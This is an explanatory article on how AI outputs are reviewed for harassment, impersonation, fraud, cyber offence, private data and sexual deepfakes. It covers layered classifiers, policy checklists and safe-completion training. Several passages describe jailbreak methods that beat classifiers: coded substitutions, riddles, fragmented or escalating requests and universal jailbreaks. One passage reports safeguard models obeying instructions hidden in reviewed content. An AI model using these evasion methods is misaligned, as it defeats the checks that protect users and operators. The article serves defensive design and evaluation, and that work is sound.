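# Reviewing AI outputs for misuse: harassment, impersonation, deception, cyberattacks, private data and sexual deepfakes

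## What an output review does and where it sits

An output review checks what an AI system has produced, which may be text, an image, code, or a command it is about to run on someone's computer. A reviewer compares the output with rules and decides whether it may reach the user. The reviewer may be a small classifier (a model that sorts content into categories), a general language model working from a written policy, or a person. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use output review to catch harassment, messages forged in a real person's name, working attack code, private addresses, and sexual pictures of people who never agreed to them. Reviews can happen before or after the user gets the output.

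### One request, from prompt to account review

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a politician to ChatGPT and asks it to add a brown envelope in the politician's hand and a businessman across the desk. The photograph and the wording are harmless, but the finished picture may pass for evidence of a bribe. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document for an image model released in April, describes the stages such a request goes through.

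The first safeguard is training. OpenAI trained the model's thinking mode, which reasons and uses tools before it draws, to respond to a harmful request with a harmless picture. This kind of response, called a safe completion, helps as far as policy allows and leaves out the harmful detail. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, thinking mode produced a violating image in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% for the faster instant mode.

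Next, classifiers check the prompt and block it if it violates policy. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about content policies, examines the text and the uploaded photograph. If everything passes, the generator creates the picture, and the second model examines it before the user sees it. For biological risks, reasoning models and human reviewers also search for misuse later, and OpenAI suspends some accounts where it finds a continuing pattern. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, adds a joint analysis of the prompt and uploaded image to detect malicious edits, which is the check the envelope request needs.

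Text systems follow much the same order. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a model with advanced hacking ability, lists refusals learned in training, then classifiers around the model, then later detection of abuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards), Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, which left about one in twelve for the other layers. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

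The layers outside the model also matter because further training by a third party can remove the model's internal safeguards, while controls on the platform that serves it can persist, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026). Those controls no longer apply once somebody runs a downloaded model on their own machine.

Anyone auditing such a system needs to know which layer stopped a request, because each layer leaves a different trace. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's API ends the response with the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier stops it and returns an error code when an input check fails, while the model's own refusal looks like ordinary text. A classifier stop is technically a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it.

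### Why a check on the prompt is not enough

Many requests are dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of penetration testing in a description of the cybersecurity safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. In penetration testing, security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. They gain access, raise their privileges and develop exploits, as a criminal would. The difference is who does the work and on whose authority, and a prompt is rarely enough to establish either, because anyone can claim to have permission.

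The output gives the reviewer firmer evidence because it contains what the system supplied. The reviewer can then assess operational uplift, meaning practical help that brings a person closer to doing harm than search engines, textbooks, existing tools and other AI models already would. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have given an attacker substantial uplift, while a model that finds it now provides none because every scanner detects it. The output is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who sees all of it still can't determine the uplift from the output alone.

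Two rates describe how well a reviewer does. The detection rate is the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag usually raises both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers set to block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through.

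OpenAI measured a prompt check and an output check on the same policy-violating images, so its tests show how much the output check adds. An automated grader identified the violating images by consensus of ten judgements.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Prompt check detects | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Output check detects | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
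| At least one detects | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Neither detects | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the prompt check alone would have let 156 violating images through, and the output check caught 129 of them. The prompt check was also worth keeping because it caught 60 images that the output check missed. Thinking mode has a lower detection rate, but it produced far fewer violating images, so in both modes under 1% of all attempts led to a violating image that no check caught. A detection rate on its own can therefore make the safer generator look worse. All the prompts were adversarial, and OpenAI gave no false-positive rate with these figures, so they don't show how many harmless pictures the checks block.

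How much the checks have to block also depends on the subject. In tests of the 2.5 series, 10.4% of sexual prompts to the Sunburst model ended in a safe picture, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. For political prompts, 90.4% ended in a safe picture, and the safeguards blocked 9.2%.

### What the reviewer gets to see

In the narrowest kind of review, the reviewer sees only the output. This keeps attention on what the system supplied, regardless of any story in the prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, that output classifiers did better than prompt classifiers on held-out attacks. But an output can mean something different once the prompt is known. In the successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe attackers who had a model replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent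 words, or answer in riddles. The key to the code was in the prompt, so the output looked bland to a reviewer who hadn't seen the prompt. Reviewing the output alone also produces false positives. OpenAI warns in the developer guide to its moderation models that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content being refused.

A reviewer that reads the prompt and the output together can catch such substitutions but may still miss a request spread over many turns. Some of the people Anthropic paid to attack its classifiers escalated gradually, and some broke a harmful task into innocuous-looking parts. A reviewer needs to see the whole conversation, and sometimes several conversations, to detect these patterns. For Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' handling of context across conversations and broadened its monitoring of users it assesses as high risk. Broader monitoring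 reduces users' privacy. Ansari observes that monitoring each query directly affects the user in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

AI systems that read files and use tools bring in material that neither the user nor the model typed. The checks on Claude Fable models cover memory, connected services, web search results and files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A document that a user merely attached can therefore cause a block. OpenAI's moderation covers the arguments a model passes to a tool and the tool's results, where these appear in the conversation, but not tool names, descriptions or schemas.

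A review can also fail to cover some media. OpenAI's current moderation model does not classify audio, and it checks several categories, including harassment, hate and sexual content involving minors, only in text. If an application submits an image without text, the model returns a score of zero for each of those categories because it has not checked them. A designer who reads that zero as a clean result will leave a gap in the review.

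### During the answer, before delivery, or afterwards

Chat products usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. A streaming reviewer therefore scores the text after each token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete output will be harmful.

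This is harder than judging a finished text, because the training label describes the whole answer, and a harmful answer can open the same way as a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this in two ways when they trained a low-compute streaming reviewer. They averaged its raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word would not stop an answer. They also weighted each position in training in proportion to exp(*z*/*τ*), where *z* is the averaged score at that position and *τ* is a constant set to 1. Positions that look harmless then have little effect on training, while a confident alarm in a harmless answer is penalized heavily, which suits the task because a single flag ends the answer.

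A system that streams its answers cannot take back text the user has already read, and any delay between flagging an answer and stopping it lets more text through. In Anthropic's first test programme, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One attack looked completely successful until the researchers traced the result to this error.

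A review before delivery can start only once the output is complete. This is natural for images, but it makes users wait longer for text. Some applications unintentionally review text only after the user has seen it. For example, OpenAI's moderation scores for a streamed response arrive only after the model has finished, so an application that displays the text as it streams will check the scores too late to block it. A moderation step can also return an error instead of a score, so the designer has to decide in advance whether to deliver unscored outputs.

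Later review can use slower models and human judgement, and it can draw on everything an account has done. In a statement on community safety, OpenAI says it investigates in depth the small set of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, and notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Later review can't recall an output, so the review has to come before delivery if one answer is enough to do the damage, as with a working exploit or a sexual image of a classmate. Later review is needed to catch a run of mildly unpleasant messages about the same person, since each one may pass a live check and only the account history shows the campaign.

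### History: from moderation scores to exchange classifiers

Automated review began with text that people wrote. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites Perspective API, a classifier that scores comments for attributes such as toxicity and threat. BlueDot also mentions a study in which the classifier was significantly more likely to rate a text as toxic if the text was in German.

In August 2022 OpenAI released a moderation endpoint, a service that scored text for categories such as hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, by Todor Markov and colleagues, described how the company had built the classifier. The paper appeared the same month and was presented at a conference in 2023. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model, which is a model trained specifically to classify prompts or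 outputs as safe or unsafe. Developers could download it, run it themselves and change the categories by rewriting its instructions.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, was aimed at attackers who try to get past the review. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model without safety training generated example prompts and answers for each kind. The researchers then multiplied the examples by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak methods, and trained one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. This system and its successor guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The same design can be used for other kinds of misuse, but the reported scores apply only to these weapons.

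Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. Over an estimated 4,720 hours, no one submitted an attack that answered all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. On a sample of those attack prompts, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a refined version for chemical weapons cut the success rate of a separate set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. In a later public challenge, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across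 most questions in a domain.

The successor, from January 2026, was a response to attackers who scattered a request in fragments through harmless material or disguised the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that judges the output together with its prompt. To reduce computation, they added a lightweight first stage that refuses nothing itself but passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the decision on those exchanges combines its score (weight 0.55) with that of the stronger classifier (0.45).

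| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final system is clearly cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running the model. The evidence that it is more robust rests on small counts. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. Four attacks on the older system drew answers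 to all eight questions and none on the final system did, which also suggests an improvement. However, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic advertises an 87% fall in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older system, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the fall about a third. These refusal rates also aren't strictly false-positive rates, because the refused traffic may include some real attacks.

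## Writing the checklist

A checklist usually starts from a broad worry, such as people using a chatbot to frighten someone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on November 12, 2026, forbids customers to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". This is clear enough as notice to customers, but a reviewer judging a single output needs more specific guidance. A landlord's eviction letter intimidates the tenant who gets it, and a gangster's speech in a screenplay might intimidate someone too, so one careful reviewer could block both and another neither.

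Written categories reduce such disagreement but don't remove it. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 34,248 prompts and exchanges that the chipmaker Nvidia built for training guard models. Twelve annotators worked from one list of harms, each item got at least three annotations, and a quality team audited 10–15% of every batch, but agreement was still only about 74%.

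Annotators could mark an ambiguous item "Needs Caution", which lets the operator decide later whether to block such items. If nothing on the list fitted, they chose "Other" and could describe the harm in their own words. The team turned those descriptions into nine finer categories, including malware and fraud. A guard model with the longer list in its prompt also got better at telling safe items from unsafe ones, because the test data contained harms, such as phishing, that the core list lacked.

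### The parts of a rule

A usable rule has a definition, a statement of what it covers, exceptions, a severity scale and an action for each level. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a model that classifies text by a policy in its prompt, recommends a similar layout: an instruction, definitions, criteria for violating and safe content, and four to six short examples from both sides of the boundary. It also advises writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", and to send ambiguous cases to a person.

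The instruction should specify what the reviewer is judging. In a sample spam policy from the same guide, each item gets one label for what it contains and another for what the user is asking for. A request to write a sales message with ten links scores 0 for content and 2 for the request. An output review mainly needs the content label.

Definitions matter most where two rules could cover the same output. OpenAI's moderation service reserves "hate" for attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability. Its definition gives hateful content about chess players as an example of harassment, so reviewers can classify attacks on other groups not defined by such characteristics the same way.

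Exceptions are harder to write because they rest on different kinds of evidence. A reviewer can recognize some from the output. Anthropic's rule against impersonation allows "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", so the reviewer can look for the disclosure, and OpenAI's category for sexual content excludes sex education, which is also recognizable from the text. Anthropic allows security testing if the system's owner has authorized it, but that permission doesn't show in the output, so the company runs a verification programme in which security professionals apply for adjusted safeguards. The permission is then tied to the account, and the reviewer doesn't have to infer it from a conversation.

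If a rule on intimate images excepts "consensual" ones without naming the proof it accepts, any user can likewise claim the exception by typing the word. The journalism exception in Anthropic's section on surveillance applies only if the work doesn't serve the purposes that the section prohibits, so the reviewer still has to decide whether the purpose is prohibited before applying the exception.

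Some rules should have no exceptions, and their wording should make that clear. Otherwise, reviewers will apply the fiction exception from a neighbouring rule. Anthropic's ban on sexualizing minors, for example, explicitly covers fictional settings and role-play.

Severity determines how strongly the operator responds. In OpenAI's sample spam policy, an unwanted advertisement is level 2, while a phishing message is level 4 and is also escalated. Reviewers must lower the severity by one when a case is unclear, but the levels are 0, 2, 3 and 4, so they can't apply this rule to an unclear level 2 case.

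### A complete rule: threatening messages to a named person

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Judge the output together with the conversation. Return a level from 0 to 3 and one sentence of explanation. If you cannot tell whether the person is real, return "unclear", and a human reviewer decides before delivery. |
| Definitions | *Threat*: a statement that the sender, or someone acting for the sender, will or may kill, injure or sexually assault a person, or damage that person's property. *Named person*: a real individual whom a reader could recognize from a name, username, workplace or other context. |
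| Covered | Text, audio or images that threaten a named person or someone close to them, and that the user could send or post. Conditional threats count, and so do hints of harm combined with a detail such as a child's school. Rewording or translating a threat counts as writing it. |
| Excepted | News and evidence: quoting an existing threat in order to report it. Fiction: threats to invented characters. Education and defence: explaining how to recognize or answer threats, without a real target. Lawful warnings: announcing a complaint, a lawsuit or a call to the police. A claim that the recipient consents is not an exception. |
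| Level 3 | A threat to kill, injure or assault that includes a detail useful for carrying it out, such as an address or daily routine, or that the user intends to carry out. Withhold the output and alert a human reviewer at once. |
| Level 2 | Any other threat to kill, injure or assault. Withhold the output, offer a firm message without the threat, and log the event. |
| Level 1 | A threat to property only. Withhold the output and offer the same alternative. |
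| Level 0 | No threat to a named person, or an exception applies. Deliver the output. |
| Examples | A message promising a named former partner a beating unless they reply: 2. The same message with the former partner's street and the time they leave for work: 3. A letter telling a named tenant that the landlord will sue over unpaid rent: 0. A scene in which a moneylender threatens to injure an invented debtor: 0. The same scene with the name and workplace of the user's neighbour: 2. A summary, for the police, of threats that the user has received: 0. |

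A one-line category would have left several of these examples undecided. OpenAI's moderation service defines "harassment/threatening" as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm towards any target, and a reviewer could read that as covering the moneylender's scene or the summary for the police. In two pairs, the examples differ by a single fact, so a reviewer can see which fact changes the answer. The neighbour example also rules out the obvious way to misuse the fiction exception.

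The rule is about 350 words long. That should put it within the 400 to 600 tokens that worked best in OpenAI's early tests, although the model can handle policies of around 10,000 tokens.

Before using such a rule, its author should have two people apply it to the same few dozen outputs, then rewrite any part they interpret differently. OpenAI suggests also running a draft policy through its model to find definitions that are too broad. This is quick, but a model can consistently apply a rule in a way its author didn't intend.

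### How published lists divide the same harms

*Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a collection from the research institute Ai2, covers 26 published risk lists, which differ widely. The list for Meta's Llama 2 model has three risk areas, while one that Anthropic used for adversarial testing has 20. Another, *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, puts doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) under hate and harassment, though most designers would look for it under privacy.

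The table below compares five lists that serve different purposes. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) uses its list to test moderation systems, and Nvidia used Aegis 2.0 to train them. OpenAI's moderation categories are the labels that a deployed classifier returns. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are rules for customers. "None" means no category names the harm.

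| | BELLS-O | Aegis 2.0 | OpenAI moderation | Anthropic policy | OpenAI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 11 categories | 12 core, 9 finer | 13 categories | 15 universal sections | 5 groups |
| Harassment | None (stalking is in Privacy) | Harassment; Threat | Harassment; harassment/threatening | Cruel or abusive conduct | Protect people |
| Impersonation | None (nearest: Harmful Manipulation) | None (nearest: Fraud/Deception) | None | Disinformation; deceptive campaigns; democratic processes | Empower people; likeness is in Respect privacy |
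| Deception | Harmful Manipulation | Fraud/Deception; Manipulation; Misinformation (all finer) | None (nearest: illicit) | Disinformation; deceptive campaigns; fraud | Empower people |
| Cyber offence | Cyber | Malware (finer) | None (nearest: illicit) | Computer systems; malware also in fraud | Protect people |
| Private data | Privacy | PII/Privacy | None | Privacy and identity; doxxing is in surveillance | Respect privacy |
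| Sexual deepfakes | Sexual Content | None (nearest: Sexual) | None (nearest: sexual) | Cruel or abusive conduct | Protect people |
| Evasion | None (separate list of jailbreaks) | None | None | Platform abuse; other platforms' safeguards are in fraud | Protect people |

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) puts sexual deepfakes in yet another category, listing non-consensual intimate imagery among dangerous or illegal activities, next to violent extremism and self-harm. Google explains in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it regrouped existing prohibitions without adding any. It also explicitly named phishing and malware as ways of compromising security. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the policy also prohibits deceptive content and allows exceptions in certain cases.

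Reviewers look for different things depending on where the checklist puts sexual deepfakes. If they are listed under "sexual content", the reviewer measures how explicit a picture is and may give a fake nude of a colleague the same score as a picture of an invented adult. The reviewer has to ask who is pictured and whether that person agreed if deepfakes are listed under "abuse" instead.

Waibl and colleagues wrote a new list of categories for the BELLS-O benchmark because they found earlier lists too detailed, incomplete or lopsided. Some had several entries for cyberattacks but put assault, drug offences and harassment into one category. BELLS-O has no separate category for harassment either, so a threat to a named person could go under Physical Harm, Privacy or Harmful Manipulation. The benchmark also leaves out borderline cases, so a good score doesn't show that a reviewer can settle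 them.

The output test excluded hate speech because the prompts in that category were mostly hateful statements, and the model's replies tended to agree without adding harmful information. An operator who doesn't want a chatbot to agree with such statements needs a rule against it, which a list designed for prompts may not include.

Each of these lists would need changes before it could work as the checklist for an output review. For instance, a designer who starts from OpenAI's moderation categories has to add rules for impersonation, private data and intimate pictures of real people.

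### Rules learned in training and rules supplied as text

A reviewer can learn a rule during training or read it each time it makes a decision. Traditional classifiers are trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled according to a policy, and they learn what the harmful ones have in common. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is never given the policy itself, and that changing the policy means retraining the classifier. Customers who use someone else's classifier have even less control. OpenAI warns that customers may have to recalibrate policies that rely on its moderation model's scores as it upgrades the model.

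OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI released them in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b, which anyone can download. The developer puts the policy in the system message and the content in the user message. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a decision in the format the policy specifies, such as a 0 or 1, or a label with rule numbers and a short reason. The method comes from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

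A developer can change a rule just by editing the text. OpenAI often launches models with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in real use. Developers can also share policies with each other. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives accuracy figures from three tests. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it applied all of them correctly. The other two tests used public datasets and were scored by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and detection rate *D* as 2*PD*/(*P* + *D*).

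| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46.3% may still mean that the model judges most individual policies correctly. If there were ten policies and the model judged each correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all ten right on 0.926¹⁰, or about 46%, of the items. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. The comparison with the ordinary gpt-oss models is more informative, because it shows that training on policies added 13.8 points for the large model and 11.5 for the small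 one, while the difference between the two sizes was under three points. The general models in the table are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

Reasoning over a policy is slow and takes a lot of compute. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning. The probe-based system of Cunningham and colleagues needs far less, though the workloads differed. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI reduces the compute needed by using small classifiers to pick out the relevant content and sending only that to Safety Reasoner. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in parallel with the answer, and the system intervenes if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe.

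OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. The model can also invent content in its reasoning, such as wording that isn't in the policy it received. An auditor should therefore check any rule it quotes against the actual policy before accepting its explanation.

The models may also follow instructions hidden in the content under review. OpenAI tested whether a user message could make them output a phrase that the system message had restricted. The large model passed 72.8% of these tests and the small one 51.2%. Each scored lower than the gpt-oss model it came from. OpenAI considers this minor because it doesn't intend the models for conversation with users, but the content under review arrives in the user message, and an attacker may have influenced it.

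Supplying rules as text makes the most sense for a new or fast-changing kind of misuse, when few labelled examples exist. Once a rule is stable and human reviewers have checked many decisions, those decisions can be used to train a cheaper classifier. With either method, the log should record which version of the rule applied. The changelog of OpenAI's usage policies has 14 entries since February 2021, so a decision that looks wrong today may have been right under an earlier version.

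### When one output breaks several rules

Suppose a chatbot writes an email in the name of a real bank manager. The email quotes a customer's home address and links to a fake login page. It breaks the rules on impersonation, private data and fraud, so three reviewers could each choose a different label.

Overlap sometimes means that rules should be merged. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the restrictions were spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new policy puts them in one section on deceptive campaigns, though impersonation still appears in three sections.

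The bank email involves separate harms, so merging the rules would lose information. It is better to record every rule the output breaks and let the most severe one decide the action. Similarly, when Ghosh and colleagues had three language models judge each response, they decided whether it was safe by majority vote but recorded every category that any of the models named. In its spam policy, OpenAI likewise applies the most severe policy when spam appears with abuse or violence. Under that policy, the phishing link makes the bank email level 4, whatever the other rules would require.

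Rules without exceptions should come first, above all the rule on sexual content involving minors, because no later finding can excuse the output. The other rules follow in order of severity. For each rule, the reviewer checks the definition, then the exceptions, then the level. An exception applies only to its own rule, so a "parody" label may excuse a fake speech by a politician but does not affect whether a sexual picture of the same politician is allowed. In a live chat, the reviewer can stop as soon as one rule requires it to withhold the answer, and check the rest afterwards for the record.

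Putting every rule into one prompt takes less computation than checking each rule separately, but OpenAI found that each added policy reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. Google's guard model ShieldGemma, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as built for one policy at a time, has to run again for each category. When the checklist is long, a quick classifier can first pick out the few rules that might apply, and the reviewer then reads only those. The classifier has to include too many rules rather than too few, because the reviewer never checks the rules that the classifier leaves out.

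## Telling explanation from practical help with harm

A checklist gives the reviewer subjects to watch for, but most outputs on those subjects are harmless. A history of bank fraud, a crime novel and a bank's warning to its customers all describe fraud, and the reviewer has to find the few outputs that would help someone commit it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing with this distinction in mind. Under the old policy, the model refused any prompt that seemed to seek advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy forbids "meaningful facilitation", meaning an answer that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The model can now answer a question about car thieves' tactics with a broad overview of commonly known methods, but not with anything more detailed.

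### Six questions to ask of an output

The word "materially" leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement. It helps to break the decision into smaller questions, starting with those the reviewer can answer from the output alone.

1. How specific is the output? Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, a study of AI assistants for biology, lists six signs of operational detail: ordered steps, exact quantities or settings, advice on improving results, troubleshooting, sources of supply, and readiness for immediate use. An output with none of these is usually an explanation.
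2. Can someone act on it as it stands? The reviewer estimates how much work remains. A message that needs only a name filled in is nearly finished, and a command that an AI agent is about to run needs no further work at all.
3. Does it supply the step that is hard to get? Many harmful projects depend on one or two steps that stop most people, such as obtaining a restricted material or making an unreliable exploit work every time. Help with such a step matters more than pages about the easy ones.
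4. Is it aimed at a real target? A named person, company or computer system leaves less room for an innocent reading. The user's stated purpose belongs here too: under OpenAI's policy, the model declines even a general answer if the user has said they want to blow up a building.
5. What does it add to the baseline? The baseline is what the person could already do without this model's help.
6. How bad is the worst plausible use? A stolen streaming password and an epidemic call for very different levels of caution.

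If an output is general and nobody could act on it, the reviewer can usually deliver it after the first two questions, unless the user has announced a harmful purpose. If someone could use it immediately against a real victim, the reviewer can usually withhold it without working out the baseline. The last two questions decide the cases in between. The reviewer doesn't add the answers up into a score. Severity also determines how much doubt the reviewer can accept, which is the reasoning behind the safety margin Anthropic set for its Fable 5 classifiers.

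### One phishing question, four answers

Suppose a user asks how criminals get office workers to hand over their passwords by email. The user is asking about phishing, a fraud in which the sender poses as someone the victim trusts. A chatbot could answer in at least four ways.

An overview would explain that the criminal poses as a bank or a colleague, invents a reason to hurry, and links to a fake login page. A staff briefing would also cover which pretexts work best on people who pay invoices, why they work, and which habits protect against them, but would not include a finished message. A template would be a complete email from an unnamed IT department, with blanks for the recipient's name and the link. A targeted message would address a real accounts clerk by name, appear to come from the clerk's manager, and mention a supplier the clerk had written about online.

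| | Overview | Staff briefing | Template | Targeted message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific? | General method | Pretexts for one kind of job | Full wording | Full wording and personal details |
| Usable as it stands? | No | No | After filling two gaps | Yes |
| Hard step supplied? | No | No | Partly: fluent, convincing text | Yes: research on the victim |
| Real target? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Added to the baseline? | Almost nothing | Some collecting and sorting | The writing, above all in a foreign language | The research and the writing |
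| Worst plausible use? | A vague idea of the fraud | A better choice of pretext | Stolen passwords at many firms | Theft from this clerk's firm |
| Decision | Deliver | Deliver | Withhold; offer the briefing | Withhold; alert a human reviewer |

The line falls between a briefing on how phishing works and a template for a phishing message. A criminal who reads the briefing still has to write the message, and a company needs the same information to train its staff. Anthropic lists security awareness training as a benign use that its cyber classifiers should not interfere with, while phishing that delivers malware is on its prohibited list. Other safeguards cover fraud without malware.

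The template is the hardest of the four to judge. It has no victim yet, and similar emails are easy to find in a spam folder. But it is nearly ready to send, and it gives fluent text to a sender who may write the language badly. Companies can also use it for phishing drills, and an operator that has verified such a company can allow templates on that account. For an anonymous user, it is better to withhold the template by default, because the briefing already answers the user's question.

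A message targeted at a particular victim gives an attacker the most help, because researching each victim used to take a person's time. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) cites several studies in which language models wrote effective phishing emails, and it lists automated research on victims among the misuses that may become possible as models improve.

An output's format doesn't reliably show whether it explains a harm or helps someone cause it. A sample phishing email with its warning signs labelled looks like teaching material, but someone can delete the labels and use it as a template. A list of steps for reporting a phishing email doesn't help criminals, even though it is written as instructions.

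### Training the model to stop at the line

The reviewer has less to catch if the model itself leaves out the harmful detail. Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same electrical specifications for igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the more neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the other. OpenAI's announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, points out that such a user might be preparing a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building explosives, and that the prompt doesn't show which.

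GPT-5 gave no figures in reply to the neutral prompt. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered a circuit template. The data sheets contain several of the figures that GPT-5 withheld, so withholding them mainly delays a patient user. The answer is still reasonable, because a licensed professional should be working from those data sheets anyway.

In the first of two training stages, OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a prompt and has a reasoning model answer it. A judge model with access to the policy removes unsafe answers, and the new model learns from the rest without seeing the policy text. It learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion with general guidance, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives.

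In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and receives a reward for each. One reward model scores safety *s* from 0 to 1, with 0 for a severe or definite violation of policy and intermediate values for minor or borderline ones. Another scores helpfulness *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying goals with safe alternatives. The reward is the product:

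*r* = *h* × *s*

With invented scores for the fireworks question, a full answer might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A flat refusal might get *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for the same reward. General guidance with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them would not work as well, because a dangerous answer could then get as much reward as a flat refusal just by being helpful.

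The product can still reward the model for trading a small violation for more help. A full answer that violates the policy only slightly, with *s* = 0.8, would score 0.8, more than the general guidance. How often this happens depends on how strictly the safety model scores borderline answers.

### How well safe completions worked

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a controlled experiment. They trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and varied only the safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two released models that differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 anonymized prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds about illicit activity, and each model answered every prompt four times. An automated grader marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from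 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts by apparent intent.

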